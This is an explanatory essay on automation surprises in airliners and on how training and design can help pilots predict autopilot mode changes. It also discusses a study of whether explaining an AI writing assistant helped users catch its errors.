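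Airlines often deal with a fault in the automation by giving pilots an extra step that avoids it. On some MD-80s, adjusting the vertical speed during a climb or descent could make the aircraft fly through its selected altitude, so pilots had to re-arm the altitude after every adjustment. To deal with the MD-80's altitude hold error, they pressed the altitude hold button again after each change of speed, which restored the mode if it had changed. Pilots did not have to notice or understand the fault, but they had to remember the step, and Vakil and Hansman report no test of how reliably they did so.

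Procedures can also add work at busy times, as the response to a crash near Cali, Colombia, shows. On 20 December 1995, a controller cleared a Boeing 757 to fly to a beacon called Rozo. The crew apparently typed "R" into the flight computer and chose the first beacon on the list, which was near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it, and by the time the crew turned back they were too low and too far off their path to clear a mountain. A bulletin then told pilots of the 757 and 767 to check the latitude and longitude of any beacon whose name was not unique. It acknowledged that this might be impractical during an approach, which is when the Cali crew made their mistake, and told pilots in that case to tune the beacon by hand and listen for its identifying signal.

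Some airlines no longer let their pilots use large parts of the automation. Pilots then have fewer modes to select, but the autopilot may still enter others on its own.

Mauro and colleagues criticise training that covers only procedures, because it leaves pilots unprepared when something happens that no procedure describes. They think pilots can do without the engineering details but should learn four things about each mode:

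- what it controls, such as pitch or thrust
- what data it uses, and where the data come from
- what target it is trying to reach
- what it will do if it reaches the target, or fails to

Each of these would have helped with a problem described earlier. Pilots who knew what data MCAS used would have known that one faulty sensor could trigger it. At Orly, the crew needed to know that the autopilot's target was the selected altitude. The list does not explicitly include conditions that prevent a mode from engaging, such as the 1,000-foot condition for levelling off after a go-around, so an instructor would have to add them. Mauro and colleagues based the list on their survey and did not test whether teaching it improves pilots' predictions.

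Because pilots tend to forget rules they seldom need, Vakil and Hansman suggest spending more simulator time on mode changes that are rare but have serious consequences. An airline might use flight recorder data to find which changes each pilot has not met recently, and have the pilot practise those.

In a 2012 study summarised in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), Kulesza and colleagues taught people how a music recommender chose songs. The lessons made people's mental models more accurate and left them more satisfied with the recommendations. This is evidence that teaching can work, but satisfied users are not necessarily good at catching a system's mistakes.

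Rismani and colleagues tested this more directly with an AI writing assistant. They asked 48 people who knew little about such tools to write a cover letter. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model generated suggestions and how the software filtered them. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

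The people who watched the longer video understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more mistakes, though the researchers had predicted fewer. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups requested and edited suggestions about equally often, and their letters were otherwise similar in quality. The longer-video group found the assistant somewhat easier to use, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

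Rismani and colleagues suggest that knowing how the assistant worked may have led people to trust it too much. Hearing that the software filtered the suggestions could have had that effect. Native language is another possible explanation, since only 10 of the 24 people in this group were native English speakers, compared with 16 in the other. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but the groups were so small that they could have missed one. The longer video may also have tired people.

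Participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, so believing it was always right was probably not their problem. Neither video seems to have covered where to expect errors or how to check for them. Those would be better subjects for training if the aim is for users to correct the system.

### Designing the system around the operator's model

Vakil and Hansman originally meant to write guidelines for designers, but found that many already existed, including advice to make systems simple and consistent. They instead proposed the Operator Directed Process, in which the training material is written before the system is built, rather than afterwards as is usual.

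The process starts with analysing what the automation has to do. Designers and experienced operators then write a model of the system for the operator, which has to explain every behaviour that matters in use, including in emergencies. The training material follows from this model, and the software specification follows from the training material. If the engineers cannot build what the training material describes, they have to change the operator's model and check that people can still understand it. Regulators would later compare the finished system with the model and the training material, as well as with its specification.

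Under this process, an engineer who wanted the 737's two-second linger timer would have had to explain it to pilots before adding it. The explanation might have been so awkward that the engineer looked for another solution. If not, the timer would at least have been in the training material. Designers would also record the reasons for their decisions, so people modifying the aircraft years later would be less likely to add rules that contradicted the old ones.

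Vakil and Hansman tried an early version of the process on a small electronic device that hospital doctors used to record their charges. It replaced paper cards, and the operator's model was a stack of cards with some added abilities, such as sorting itself. The developers repeatedly showed prototypes to doctors and learned that doctors sometimes needed to enter more than one charge a day for a patient, which they had done on paper by writing very small. The developers added this feature while keeping the idea of a card. When they found minor errors while writing the manual, they corrected the software instead of explaining the errors in the manual.

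Eleven doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital used the device for two weeks. All considered the ten-minute training session adequate, and about 90% found the device easy to use. Vakil and Hansman call the results compelling but acknowledge that they did not compare the process with an ordinary one.

The results are weak evidence that the method would work for an autopilot. Hospital administrators chose the doctors, who got to keep the handheld computer, and some hardly used it. Writing formal training material before the software was supposed to be the main difference from ordinary practice, but the developers drew storyboards of the screens instead. Nobody tested whether the doctors could predict what the device would do, and an electronic card has far less behavior to predict than an autopilot that changes modes by itself.

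The process can also lead designers to leave out a function they cannot make understandable. Rarely used modes are obvious candidates, but designers cannot decide only by how often a mode is used. Pilots, for example, need go-around mode even though they seldom use it.

### The dispute over reducing complexity

Mauro and colleagues accept that better interfaces might make the pilot's job easier, but argue that the complexity of the automation itself "cannot be substantially reduced". Their reason is that aircraft fly in a complicated and changing environment, which the automation has to handle with very little help from the pilots. They therefore focus on training. Vakil and Hansman instead want designers to limit complexity to what operators can understand, even if the system then does less.

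Both positions fit some of the evidence. Whether an aircraft can meet an altitude restriction during a descent depends on several changing quantities. No designer can remove them, although a display can show the result of the calculation. But the environment does not explain every rule. When researchers kept turning the altitude knob during a descent in flight level change mode, the 737 began to add power at once and followed the changing target. The Boeing 757, 767 and 777 and the Airbus A320 waited until the knob stopped. These aircraft all fly in the same airspace, so the environment cannot require the 737's rule.

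Mauro and colleagues also assume that pilots should intervene very little. If pilots did more of the work, the automation could do less and might be simpler. But pilots could also get more tired and fly less precisely, two problems that automation has helped to reduce.

The case for a limit has its own gaps. Vakil and Hansman leave it to future research to find out how many modes or transitions pilots can handle, and whether their ability to monitor the automation drops sharply at some point. They also have no example of an autopilot designed with their process. Changing a rule can also produce a different surprise. The revised A320 avoids a sudden climb, but it can keep descending away from its selected altitude.

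The evidence therefore supports removing complexity that the task does not require, such as inconsistent rules and undocumented timers, but it does not show how much complexity would remain. Developers have less control over a trained AI model, because nobody can write its behaviour to match a manual. They can still limit an AI agent's tools and require approval for certain actions, because these rules are part of the ordinary software around the model.

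### Choosing a remedy for one failed test

One scenario in Mauro and colleagues' survey shows how an evaluator might choose. A pilot is taking off from a short runway with a hill ahead and wants to turn 10 degrees to avoid it. Immediately after take-off, the pilot engages the autopilot and presses the heading select button, but the aircraft keeps flying straight because the autopilot does not allow turns until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude.

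The survey asked pilots to explain the event afterwards, so the evaluator first turns it into a prediction test. Suppose 20 pilots take the test and 11 wrongly expect the aircraft to turn at once. The evaluator teaches them the rule and gives them new cases on both sides of the altitude limit. This time 19 get every case right. In a simulator, however, six of the 20 still press the button too early and wait for the aircraft to turn. (These results are invented.)

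The rule is fairly simple. It has two conditions (the pilot has pressed the button and the aircraft is above the limit) and one result, so its complexity score is 3, below the average for typical transitions. Most pilots can apply it on paper once they know it, but some do not think of it during take-off. The display doesn't help them, because most aircraft do not indicate the altitude at which turns become possible.

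| Remedy | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the rule | Pilots would know that the autopilot will not turn yet | They could forget it, because it seldom matters |
| Tell pilots to fly early turns by hand | The aircraft could turn before it reaches the limit | Pilots would have to remember the procedure and would have more to do near the ground |
| Show that the turn is waiting, and at what altitude it will begin | A pilot who presses the button too early could see why nothing happens | The pilot would find out only after take-off, and would have to look |
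| Let pilots lower the limit | The autopilot could make the turn when they need it | They could set it wrongly, or make a steep turn too close to the ground |

The evaluator should recommend the training and the procedure first, because the airline can introduce them soonest and other runways may also have hills at the end. But the simulator results suggest that knowing the rule is not enough, so the evaluator should also ask for the display. The evaluator should be more cautious about changing the limit itself, since it may be there to prevent steep turns near the ground.

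The pilots then need another simulator test, with different runways and headings. Even if all 20 pass, the true failure rate among similar pilots could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A mistake could mean hitting a hill, so the evaluator should test more pilots before relying on the new display. If some pilots still wait for a turn that does not come, the manufacturer should consider letting crews set the bank limit before take-off. Many aircraft already have a knob for changing how steeply the autopilot may bank.
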